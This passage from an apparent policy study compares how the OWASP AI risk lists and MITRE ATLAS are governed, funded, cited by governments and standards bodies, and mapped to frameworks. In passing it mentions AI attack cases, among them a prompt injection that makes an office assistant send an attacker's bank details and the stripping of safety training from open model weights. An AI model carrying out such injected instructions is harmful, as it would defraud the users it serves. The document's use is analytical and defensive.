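Outsiders can propose additions to ATLAS, and MITRE staff decide what goes in. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a new submission process that makes proposals easier and a move to monthly releases. As far as public documents show, MITRE doesn't promise contributors an answer by any date or let them appeal a rejection. In April 2026 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a file of contributor instructions in the ATLAS data repository, but no governance file or list of maintainers. MITRE warns contributors to ATT&CK, its older catalogue, that it can't add every technique they suggest and may not reply to every submission.

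In February 2026 MITRE created an ATT&CK Advisory Council, which doesn't cover ATLAS. Its twelve members advise on ATT&CK's strategy, content and quality standards but have no governing authority. MITRE calls the council independent, although two members are MITRE's chief technology officer and the head of ATT&CK. The others come from companies such as Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, from Purdue University, and from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

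The council's advice could still reach ATLAS indirectly, through ATT&CK. Most ATLAS tactics derive from ATT&CK, and Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) say in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that MITRE will update ATLAS whenever it releases a new version of ATT&CK.

### What the formal rules require

Three documents usually serve as the reference for what a consensus procedure needs. In 2000 the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The second document is the *Essential Requirements* of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write US standards. The third is Circular A-119, which the White House Office of Management and Budget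 (OMB) issues to guide federal agencies in their use of standards. It defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

Meeting these criteria has legal consequences. US law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under WTO rules, a safety regulation based on a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna as an international standard, because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A catalogue that doesn't meet the criteria gets neither advantage, although Circular A-119 doesn't stop an agency from using it.

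Measured against the circular's five attributes, the catalogues come out as follows.

| Criterion | OWASP AI lists | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Met for contributing, partly for voting | Partly met |
| Balance of interests | Absent | Absent |
| Due process | Partly met | Absent |
| Appeal | Partly met | Absent |
| Consensus | Partly met | Absent |

A student with a Slack account can start working on an OWASP list the week they join, and few formal committees are that easy to enter. Getting a binding vote is much harder, because existing voters must approve new ones. ATLAS accepts submissions from anyone, but much of its recent material came from a project run with paying members.

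ANSI's balance requirement normally prevents any single interest category, such as producers or users, from holding more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. Neither catalogue has such a limit or sorts its participants into categories. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Core Team Member* lists staff from SAP, Salesforce and UnitedHealth Group, as well as from Zenity and Cybeats, which sell security products. Wilson, the project's co-chair, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, according to Built In's *Steve Wilson*. That mix might meet ANSI's limits, but OWASP doesn't require it to.

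**Due process.** OWASP's public rules require the project to document and share its major decisions, but a single decision can pass in as little as 72 hours. ANSI requires 30 to 60 days of public comment on a draft standard and a written answer to each objection. The OWASP project usually takes longer than 72 hours over a whole document, which it develops, reviews and publishes in about four rounds of work, but its rules guarantee only the 72 hours. MITRE has made no public commitment to show drafts of ATLAS entries to outsiders or to answer their objections.

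**Appeal.** An OWASP contributor who loses an argument can appeal to the project's board. The circular calls for impartial handling of procedural appeals, and the board isn't impartial when the complaint is about its own decision or the core team it appointed. The contributor could also write to the foundation's elected board, but the project's rules give no right to a hearing there.

All three documents require more for consensus than a lack of protest. The circular defines it as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, reached after fair consideration of objections. ANSI usually requires a majority of the committee to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. Lazy consensus detects objections only from people who saw the message in time. The poll that ranks the Top 10 differs from both kinds of consensus because it adds up preferences and nobody has to respond to the minority.

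MITRE doesn't seek consensus on ATLAS, and it shouldn't when deciding whether an attack has worked against a real system. That is a question of fact, and one good demonstration should outweigh a committee's doubts. Consensus would be more useful for choices that evidence doesn't settle, such as how broadly to define a technique or which mitigations to recommend.

### Sponsors who sell the remedies

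OWASP started selling sponsorships for the AI project when it announced the 2025 list. OWASP (2024) said that the foundation's resources were limited, and named eleven first sponsors. Most sell security products, many of them for AI. These include HiddenLayer, Lakera, Lasso Security, Palo Alto Networks, Prompt Security and Snyk. Nine more sponsors joined in April 2025 and eight in March 2026. Less obvious sponsors can also have a commercial interest. Fujitsu, an IT company, said when it joined that it used OWASP's work to develop its own vulnerability scanner for language models.

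The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* lists annual fees from $7,500 for a small start-up to $35,000 for a large company at the gold level. If all 28 sponsors paid fees in that range, the project would receive between $210,000 and $980,000 a year. Losing Palo Alto Networks' fee would matter to a volunteer project, though the amount is trivial for the company.

Sponsors of the OWASP GenAI Security Project get their logo on every document it produces, badges for their own marketing, and joint webinars. *Become A Sponsor* promises that sponsorship "does not impact project governance", and no written rule gives sponsors a vote. OWASP is less clear about where the money goes. *Sponsors and Supporters* says all of it funds operations and outreach, while the appeal to new sponsors also mentions research, including gathering data on AI security.

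The OWASP GenAI Security Project also publishes a product directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, which lists 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones. Visitors can sort them by the Top 10 lists, so a manager who has just read that prompt injection is the biggest risk can go straight to companies that sell filters for it. The directory isn't reserved for sponsors, and OWASP states that a listing is not an endorsement. Vendors submit the entries themselves. OWASP reviews them for accuracy and rejects any that include "competitive positioning", according to the project's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Solutions Landscape Submission*. The review can't be very strict, because one listing contains the phrase "the industry's fastest guardrails" and another "the world's largest adversarial intelligence dataset".

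The *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter* lists maintaining the directory as one of the project's objectives, alongside the Top 10. In March 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) pointed out that larger companies had bought five of its former sponsors, and took this as a sign of its "foundational role" in "shaping the AI security market". The purchases are poor evidence of that role, since the buyers may simply have wanted the sponsors' products, but the claim shows that the project considers its effect on the market an achievement.

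Some sponsors think they are paying to help set standards. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors* (2025), the chief executive of Acuvity says that by supporting the project, "we're helping to establish critical security standards".

OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024) requires every participant to declare conflicts and step away from the discussions and decisions they affect. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who works for a filter vendor from discussions of prompt injection, including many of the people who know most about it. The detailed procedure is much narrower, covering only the foundation's directors, officers and employees, and members of committees with powers delegated by its board. A financial interest counts only if it involves OWASP itself or an organisation that OWASP does business with or is negotiating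 with. An ordinary contributor who works for a vendor is outside that procedure, even if the vendor is a sponsor.

### Influence and the opportunity for it

Sponsors have an opportunity to influence OWASP's lists because they help write them. Lasso Security says it contributes to the LLM Top 10, and NeuralTrust says it contributes to the agentic list. No public document shows that a sponsor obtained an entry, a rank or favourable wording. Prompt injection ranks first despite its low incident count, which suits companies that sell prompt filters, but practitioners with nothing to sell may fear it just as much. OWASP could help show whether commercial interest or wider concern explains the ranking by publishing the votes by type of employer.

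One security vendor's influence on the content of ATLAS is documented. In October 2024 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, released its own matrix of attacks on generative AI, built on top of ATLAS. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* reports that MITRE then worked with Zenity to add eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study. One of those techniques covers hiding an injection from its target, as in the invoice email. In September 2025 MITRE added further techniques for AI agents that it had developed with Zenity. Rock Lambros, Zenity's director of AI standards and governance, also belongs to the core team at OWASP.

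Other companies work on ATLAS through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organisation whose members propose projects, choose among them and share the cost. They also see results before the public does. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get Involved* tells prospective members that they are "at the helm" of the research programme. In 2024 the Center began a project called Secure AI to expand ATLAS, and Colter and colleagues record some of what each partner brought:

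- Intel stressed the value of AI telemetry logging, now AML.M0024.
- The bank Standard Chartered helped identify the risk that attackers strip the safety training from models whose weights they can download.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, gathered research on how attackers work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.
- HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models and also sponsors OWASP, had hidden ransomware inside an image recognition model, and its work served as an example of that kind of attack.

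Cunningham and Dotter report that by April 2026 Secure AI had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. Over a third of the 57 case studies in ATLAS therefore came through a project that members pay for. The 16 partners in the latest phase are more varied than OWASP's sponsors. They include security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also five banks and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, which buy security products and have little reason to invent risks. None of the partners are small companies or consumer groups.

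Influence doesn't necessarily distort the catalogue, because a vendor that wants a technique in ATLAS still has to show that it works. Bias is more likely in what gets studied, since attacks that interest a paying member will reach the catalogue sooner than attacks nobody wants to fund. At least one case is reassuring. Microsoft co-founded ATLAS and belongs to the Center, but MITRE published Zenity's case study, which shows how an outsider can make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give an employee the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's.

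### MITRE's government money

MITRE also depends on the US government, for which it runs research centres, and such an arrangement can be fragile. Under a contract with CISA, MITRE runs CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the numbered list of known software flaws that security tools around the world rely on. On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that the funding would lapse the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* put the agreement at $57.8 million, with an option to extend it to March 2026. CISA took up the option late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

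MITRE thanked the government for "incremental funding", as quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), but CISA later insisted that the problem had never been money, only "a contract administration issue". The difference hardly matters to the people who use CVE, because either way one agency's paperwork could have stopped the programme. In January 2026 the CVE board heard that the episode would not be repeated in March.

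ATLAS is a separate program from CVE, and companies pay for some of its growth. If its government support ended, anyone could keep using the data they had downloaded, but MITRE might stop adding to it. A cut at MITRE would also affect OWASP, which mapped its 2026 risks to CWE, another catalogue MITRE maintains. MITRE's statement after the CVE funding scare covered CWE as well. The scare is evidence about whether these catalogues will last, but it doesn't show that the government tells MITRE what to put in them.

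### The case for doing without a committee

OWASP and MITRE publish their catalogues for free, while formal standards usually cost money to read. An ISO standard takes about three years to develop, so one begun when the first OWASP list came out in 2023 would have been finished around the time OWASP published its third edition. By then attackers had moved on to AI agents, and ATLAS had been adding agent-related techniques since 2025. An individual can join OWASP's work from home, but people join ISO committees through a national standards body and usually need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings.

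Formal committees are also unbalanced, because those willing to pay to take part are mostly companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, found in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee writing AI standards. A rule on balance limits how many votes an industry has, but a patients' group would still need money to attend.

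OWASP also releases its documents under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone who thinks a list is wrong may copy it, correct it and publish the result, which a formal appeal doesn't let them do. Zenity did much the same with ATLAS, and within a year MITRE had adopted part of Zenity's version. This works best for a company with a research team and a reputation. Someone with neither can publish a better list, but customers will keep asking for OWASP's LLM01 to LLM10.

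The missing procedures matter most to people who have to follow the catalogue. When the card industry tied its rules to the latest OWASP edition in 2009, merchants faced new obligations written by volunteers who didn't have to hear their objections. Under ANSI's rules, those merchants would have had the right to take part, to get a written answer to an objection and to appeal. Those rights wouldn't have made the list more accurate, since a balanced committee can agree on something false, but they would have let merchants say that a requirement was unworkable before they had to meet it.

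OWASP could offer some of this without losing much speed. Taking public comments on each final draft for thirty days and replying to objections in writing would add perhaps two months to a list that comes out every year or two. MITRE would find this harder with ATLAS's monthly releases, but it could publish its reasons when it rejects a technique.

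## How government guidance and formal standards took the catalogues up

Official bodies can give a catalogue more or less force. Suppose a ministry is writing guidance for companies that run an email assistant like the one in the invoice example. The weakest use is to list ATLAS in the bibliography. The ministry could also recommend that security teams read the OWASP LLM Top 10 before they switch the assistant on, or sort its own advice under the list's categories, LLM01 to LLM10. The strongest use is to make the list a normative reference by requiring companies to protect the assistant against all ten risks, which is the only one of these uses that creates a rule companies could violate.

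Governments have mostly used the AI catalogues in the weaker ways. OWASP's closest link to formal standards is through a different project, the OWASP AI Exchange, whose founder has worked on two such standards.

### What seven agencies cited

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its press release, NSA (2024) said the guidance was intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies that run AI systems built by somebody else.

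The guidance's list of nineteen works cited includes ATLAS (number 3) and two OWASP texts (numbers 5 and 6). The agencies cite ATLAS once, together with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, after telling organisations to "Assess and document applicable threats, potential impacts, and risk acceptance." They cite the OWASP texts after advising the deployment team to use the developer's threat model to assess threats and plan mitigations. One is a governance checklist from the LLM project, and the other is the Machine Learning Security Top Ten, a separate OWASP list from 2023.

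The OWASP LLM Top 10 is not among the nineteen. When the agencies mention prompt injection, in a passage about checking input data, they cite guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with partners in 2023. Vendors therefore can't cite this document to show customers that the NSA recommends the LLM Top 10.

The agencies organised part of their advice by a numbered catalogue of their own, the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which CISA and NIST maintain. The guidance gives the number of the matching goal in about twenty places. For example, it tags the advice on boundaries between the AI system and the rest of the network as CPG 2.F, so readers can look up what the agencies expect. The agencies could have used ATLAS technique numbers in the same way, but the guidance mentions ATLAS only by name and cites none of its numbers.

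The bibliography also cites Google's security framework, the GitHub page of a file format for models, and a consultancy's blog post titled "Attacking AI? A real-life example!", so the agencies evidently listed whatever they thought readers would find useful. They also state that a reference to a commercial product, process or service does not imply endorsement, and that nobody may use the guidance for advertising. This disclaimer is aimed at products and can hardly be read as disavowing free catalogues, but nothing else in the guidance endorses the catalogues either.

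The citation is also out of date. In April 2024, the seven agencies cited version 4.0.0 of the ATLAS matrix, which was released before MITRE added its techniques for AI agents. The accompanying link leads to the current version, so readers who follow it today see a matrix the agencies could not have examined.

### A draft, a directory and a rival vocabulary

American officials cited the OWASP LLM Top 10 before it was finished. Steve Wilson had written version 0.1 alone over one weekend in the spring of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. By July, the US Department of Health and Human Services was referring to version 0.5 in an advisory on AI and security in the health sector. The department could not have been endorsing the final ten entries, because OWASP hadn't released them yet. US intelligence services mentioned the list in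 a research project one day after its official launch.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the list in an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes it as a best-practice reference that imposes no rules or certification requirements. The page ends with a disclaimer that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries", and its space for examples of how organisations have used the list is empty. A company can still truthfully advertise that the OECD lists the Top 10, and many readers will take that for approval.

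NIST wrote its own taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The document's taxonomy and glossary "are meant to inform other standards" by giving the field a common language. ATLAS is mainly used for the same purpose, so a US agency that wants official names for attacks doesn't have to take them from MITRE or OWASP.

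NIST and OWASP are nevertheless in contact. Slides from a talk by Vassilev, the lead author, mention a collaboration with OWASP's GenAI Security Project related to AI agents. This suggests that NIST's specialists find OWASP's volunteers worth working with, which a bibliography entry alone would not show, but it doesn't make the Top 10 a NIST document.

The table sets these uses beside the card industry's rule of 2009, the clearest case of an outside body making an OWASP list binding.

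| Text | Catalogue or list | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| US health department advisory (2023) | OWASP LLM Top 10, draft 0.5 | Citation |
| NSA and partners (2024) | ATLAS, OWASP's governance checklist and its machine learning list | Bibliography entries |
| OECD's catalogue of tools | OWASP LLM Top 10 | Directory listing with a disclaimer |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | NIST's own taxonomy | A separate vocabulary |
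| PCI DSS 1.2.1 (2009) | OWASP's web Top 10 | Normative reference |

Only the last row obliged anyone to do anything, and it concerned web applications.

### Why officials used these lists

When the NSA published its guidance in April 2024, officials who wanted to refer readers to a list of attacks on AI had few to choose from, because the formal standards bodies had nothing to offer yet. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that he started the LLM list because no comprehensive resource on LLM vulnerabilities existed, and OWASP went from his weekend draft to version 1.0 in less than half a year. A joint working group of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began work on an AI security standard, ISO/IEC 27090, in 2022 but did not publish it until October 2026. ETSI, which writes European telecommunications standards, also published its baseline security requirements for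 AI, EN 304 223, after the NSA guidance.

The lists are also free. All nineteen works cited in the NSA guidance have a web address that readers can open. The German standards institute sold the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from €233.60. A ministry that wants small companies to follow its advice will be reluctant to start by referring them to a document they have to buy.

Familiarity also helped, at least for MITRE. CISA already paid MITRE to run CVE, and security teams already used its ATT&CK framework, so ATLAS came from a known supplier.

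OWASP's volunteers also sought official attention. In 2023 Wilson said he hoped the list would become a foundation for regulators and standards bodies, and gave the EU AI Act as an example. John Sotiropoulos, of the core group, said he would love feedback from NIST, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the British centre. Within a year the British centre had put its name to guidance that cited two other OWASP texts.

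These reasons would also hold for a mediocre list if it was early, free and from a well-known organisation. The first reason has weakened now that ISO/IEC 27090 is out. But the catalogues are still free and officials are used to citing them, so they may well keep citing OWASP and MITRE alongside the formal standard.

### Did anyone check the content?

An agency that had evaluated a catalogue would normally leave some evidence of it, such as the criteria it used, the entries it found weak, or its reasons for preferring one list to another. The NSA guidance contains no such evidence, and the OECD's disclaimer rules out an evaluation.

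The agencies' choice of OWASP texts is the best evidence that somebody there considered which sources were relevant. The guidance is about machine learning systems in general, and a list of machine learning risks fits that subject better than the more famous list about language models. Experts at seven agencies may also have discussed ATLAS at length before it went into the bibliography, but the footnote would look the same if an analyst had added the link at the last minute.

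The citation still helps people argue for ATLAS inside their organisations. A security officer at a defence company can point to seven agencies that cite it and get approval without much debate. This probably matters more for adoption than anything in the matrix itself. But the officer is relying on an endorsement that the agencies didn't give, and each organisation that adopts ATLAS because of the citation makes it look better tested to the next one.

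Text submitted to a standards committee gets a different kind of scrutiny, because national delegations can object to its wording and the committee has to deal with their objections. OWASP material has entered that process, though not the Top 10.

### The OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange is separate from the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the two AI lists. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, founded it in October 2022 as a guide to AI security and privacy and gave it its present name a year later. It covers all kinds of AI, from chatbots to fraud detection, and describes controls for each threat. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, the project's home page, gives the guide's length as 384 pages. The authors have waived their copyright, so anyone may copy the text without permission or credit.

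OWASP's *AI Security Overview* refers readers who only want quick awareness of the main concerns about language models to the LLM Top 10, and warns that the list is deliberately incomplete. It refers those who want to audit an application to the AISVS. The Exchange presents itself as the comprehensive text between the two.

OWASP has described the status of the Exchange in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its *AI Exchange Charter*, OWASP presents the project as a supplier of material to formal bodies, with the goal "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". But on the overview page, it claims de facto status for the material itself, saying that the project's virtues are "effectively and informally making the AI Exchange the standard in AI security".

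OWASP writes on the home page that the Exchange "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. In the overview, OWASP puts the contribution at 70 pages for each.

### A seat without a vote

CEN and CENELEC, two bodies that write European standards, run a joint committee on AI, whose Working Group 5 drafts the security standard. Van der Veer was a member of the group for the Netherlands before OWASP joined, and he passed on material from the Exchange. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told the OWASP board that OWASP's involvement had "depended completely" on this personal role.

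A second drawback of this arrangement was that OWASP is not an official standards body. Some participants had asked what it was, and van der Veer reported that its role "wasn't always taken seriously" for that reason. So in January 2024 OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation. By van der Veer's account, the application went to a vote of the European countries and passed after six weeks. He wrote that the others in the group would from then on see the same material as input from an official liaison rather than as something he and his team had prepared.

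The status is cheap and its powers are limited. CEN-CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021) set the fee for the following year at €570 per technical committee, and van der Veer quoted about $700 per working group in 2024. A liaison organisation can:

- read the working documents;
- propose texts that the committee may turn into standards through its usual procedure;
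- send experts to the working groups, where the drafting happens.

A liaison organisation can only observe in the committee above the working group, and it has "no voting rights" at either level. National standards bodies hold the votes. The technical board can remove a liaison organisation that doesn't contribute.

In return, the organisation must ensure that its input represents the consensus view of its members or stakeholders. OWASP describes the Exchange as representing "the consensus on AI security and privacy", partly because it is aligned with the international standards. But OWASP also supplies text to those standards, so some of that alignment is with its own work. The group behind the text was fairly small, with van der Veer counting 35 experts in May 2024 and about 50 in July. OWASP now counts more than 170 authors, whom the project selects, and accepts suggestions from anyone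 else.

ISO lists OWASP as a liaison to Working Group 4 of its subcommittee on information security, in category C, which is for organisations that contribute technically to a working group and take an active part in it. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), the German institute's catalogue page for the final draft, names the same working group as responsible for ISO/IEC 27090. These two sources from outside OWASP confirm that it had a place among the people who wrote the standard, though neither records what it contributed.

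### What became of seventy pages

OWASP submitted seventy pages of text. In the draft European standard that was put out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the bibliography starts on page 55, so the committee can't have printed all seventy pages. It must have condensed the contribution heavily, used only parts of it, or both.

The draft's outline comes from Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which names five problems that security measures for high-risk systems should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The main chapter covers these five in order and, for each, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack, verbs also taken from the Act. The chapter ends with about a page on threats to generative AI, the whole subject of the OWASP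 LLM Top 10.

The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Both definitions require an attacker, so they are closer to MITRE's definition than to OWASP's. This doesn't prove that the committee copied ATLAS, because the two terms are common in the field.

The definitions also don't show whether the wording came from the Exchange. The draft credits many of its terms to EU law or to ISO, but gives no source for its definitions of the two kinds of prompt injection. The Exchange waives any right to credit, which made its text easy for a committee to use. The committee could therefore have copied a definition word for word without saying so, which makes OWASP's influence hard to demonstrate.

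The committee took its definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 27090. If OWASP wording got into that standard, some of it could have reached the European standard through such borrowing.

Comparing the Exchange with the two standards line by line would give only limited evidence of OWASP's influence. The project's "EU AI Act Flow Back" workstream brings research that the group did for the European standard into the Exchange, so a matching passage could have originated in either document. OWASP's influence is also hard to separate from van der Veer's. He founded the Exchange, works on ISO/IEC 27090, and was a Dutch representative in the European group before OWASP had any status there. According to OWASP's overview, the EU member states also elected him co-editor in CEN-CENELEC. An editor with that background would have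 influenced the text even if OWASP had never applied for a liaison.

OWASP also had a motive to emphasize its role. In February 2025, the European working group approved a draft, which went out for consultation. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, Van der Veer (2025) suggested to the board that the consultation results would be a good time to "make some noise", with the line "OWASP leads the way in pragmatic AI standards and guidelines". Board members agreed, and one asked whether anybody knew journalists.

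The ISO listing and the detail in van der Veer's messages to the board make it credible that OWASP contributed to both documents. The claim that it "shaped" them may also be fair, especially for the early drafts. But the evidence for the size of the contribution comes from OWASP, and the only figure it gives is the number of pages submitted. The long commentary in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, written by an independent consultancy, doesn't mention OWASP.

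Even a large contribution from the Exchange would be weak evidence that the committees endorse the catalogues as a whole. The committees reviewed their own drafts, so their approval covers only the wording they kept. It doesn't extend to the rest of the Exchange, to the Top 10, which other people at OWASP compile, or to MITRE's ATLAS.

### One standard published, one still a draft

ISO/IEC 27090 was published on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue page, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). It had reached the final draft stage by February, as ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS* noted at the time. The standard took about four years from start to publication.

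ISO/IEC 27090 is a formal standard, but its content is guidance. Its stated aim is to help organisations understand the consequences of attacks on AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security, it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. A company can ignore the advice without failing any requirement. In that respect the standard resembles OWASP's awareness documents more than it does the AISVS. The formal standards process adds an assurance that national bodies had the chance to object.

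The same commentary criticises the standard for dealing mainly with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaving out design flaws, accidents and insiders. The OWASP LLM Top 10 offers more advice on models that make things up, with a separate entry for misinformation.

The European draft is meant to do more, with requirements, a chapter on testing, and acceptance criteria for the results. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, though other companies may also use it. The invoice assistant would probably not be high-risk. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation, so the draft still leaves a good deal to the provider's judgement.

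The draft will not make either AI catalogue binding. Its section on normative references has one sentence: "There are no normative references in this document." It uses even ISO/IEC 27090 only as a source for definitions. Because the committee has written out what it requires, a new OWASP edition or ATLAS release can't immediately change a company's obligations, as a new web Top 10 could for merchants in 2009.

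The draft is running late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that it went out for formal comment, called the enquiry, on 7 May 2026 instead of in August 2025 as scheduled. Germany's comment round stayed open until 15 July, according to DIN (2026). OWASP credits one of its contributors with reviewing the standard that summer. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027.

The standard will have legal effect only after it is published and the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Regulators will then presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the Act's security requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Companies may still show compliance in some other way, but few will want the extra work. iTeh's entry lists the draft as "Not Harmonized", which means the EU has not yet cited it.

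CEN and CENELEC have meanwhile shortened their own procedure. A draft that passes the enquiry normally goes to a formal vote, but in 2025, with AI Act standards urgently needed, the two bodies decided that AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The enquiry remains open to every national member, which is more than OWASP's 72 hours of lazy consensus guarantees. But when the vote is skipped, the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, so a mistake that a country reported during the enquiry could still be published.

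## How crosswalks tie the catalogues to NIST and ISO documents

Companies rarely follow just one security document. A bank that runs the email assistant from the invoice example may already use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, when a customer asks how it handles the OWASP LLM Top 10. The bank can look up the overlap in a crosswalk, a table that links entries in one document to entries in another, instead of comparing the texts itself. A crosswalk also puts a list written by volunteers in the same table as formal standards, so readers can easily take them for equals.

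### What a row claims

To make a crosswalk, someone who knows the field reads an entry from each document and judges how the two relate. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains how NIST wants people to do this for its own cybersecurity publications. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, and picks a type of relationship before going through the entries pair by pair.

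The type of relationship determines how much a row claims. Suppose one document tells the bank to let its assistant send mail only to known addresses, and another tells it to limit the damage a hijacked program can do. A mapper could record that:

- the two are related, with no further detail (NIST calls a table of such rows a concept crosswalk);
- the address rule supports the broader duty "in whole or in part", perhaps as one example, since the bank could also limit the damage in other ways;
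- the address rule is a subset of the broader duty, which contains everything in the rule and more.

A bank that has only the address rule can't conclude from any of these that it has met the broader duty, unless the mapper says the rule achieves it in whole. Scarfone and colleagues report that many existing mappings don't state the relationship at all. Such tables "save people a little time", but users still have to read both texts to find out what a row means.

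A criterion's title can also mislead mappers. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, describes errors in the vendor's own data. The German cloud standard C5 has a criterion called "Access to cloud customer data", which requires providers to tell customers within 72 hours that someone has accessed their data. Mappings from eight frameworks had treated it as a rule restricting access.

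Crosswalks vary in how much outside review they receive. Unified Compliance, a commercial provider, mapped NIST's playbook for the AI RMF in less than a week. Its record of the work, *Project 37045* (2026), lists "UCF", the provider's own initials, as mapper, reviewer and approver. It also shows 124 completed citation audits at $3.50 each, with none disputed. Different people may have filled the three roles, but the record lists no one from outside the company.

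Language models are now used for some of this mapping. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) had a language model assign 20 AI security controls to categories in the FAIR-CAM risk model. Its assignments agreed well with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But it distinguished only three of eight pairs of controls that used similar words for different functions, an error much like the one with C5.

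Voicu also checked 11 of the controls by a second route, following published crosswalks through a third document. The two routes agreed on seven, with a kappa of 0.46. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted across crosswalks. Eleven controls are a small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any link that passes through a third document.

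### Three mappings and their rules

OWASP released its own crosswalk, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, on 1 September 2026. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO documents, the EU AI Act and ATLAS. The crosswalk follows a project led by Emmanuel Guilherme Junior. By April 2026, that project covered 41 entries from three lists: the LLM Top 10, the agentic Top 10 and a set of 21 data security risks.

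Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, gives the rule as a question: "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" "Address" is stronger than "relate to", but a control could address prompt injection by blocking it or merely by requiring someone to think about it. The April version has a grid of 20 frameworks against the three lists, with a tick in all 60 cells. Each tick shows that a mapping exists, but not how good the matches are.

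The same project offers companies a coverage score "in 60 seconds". Companies select the frameworks they implement and see their gaps. The score is reliable only if a company following a framework has put the mapped controls in place and those controls work against the risk.

OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* promises automated and peer-reviewed validation of contributed data. The automated checks in Guilherme Junior's project, the GenAI Security Crosswalk, cover sections, links and counts, so a person would have to catch an incorrect mapping. The project's *Security Policy* treats a mapping that misrepresents a compliance obligation as a security problem to report, alongside malicious content.

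OWASP also put a mapping into the 2026 LLM Top 10 itself, as Appendix A. Cyber Security News names eight targets:

- OWASP's agentic and data security lists;
- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE;
- NIST's AI RMF and its generative AI profile, AI 600-1;
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* counts nine external frameworks and taxonomies. None of the eight named targets is an ISO document, so a reader starting from Appendix A needs another mapping to reach ISO/IEC 42001.

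CSA's matrix is a catalogue of controls, and CSA has mapped it to other documents under a more informative rule. For each control, its mappers decide whether the other document leaves no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, gives these results for the 247 controls:

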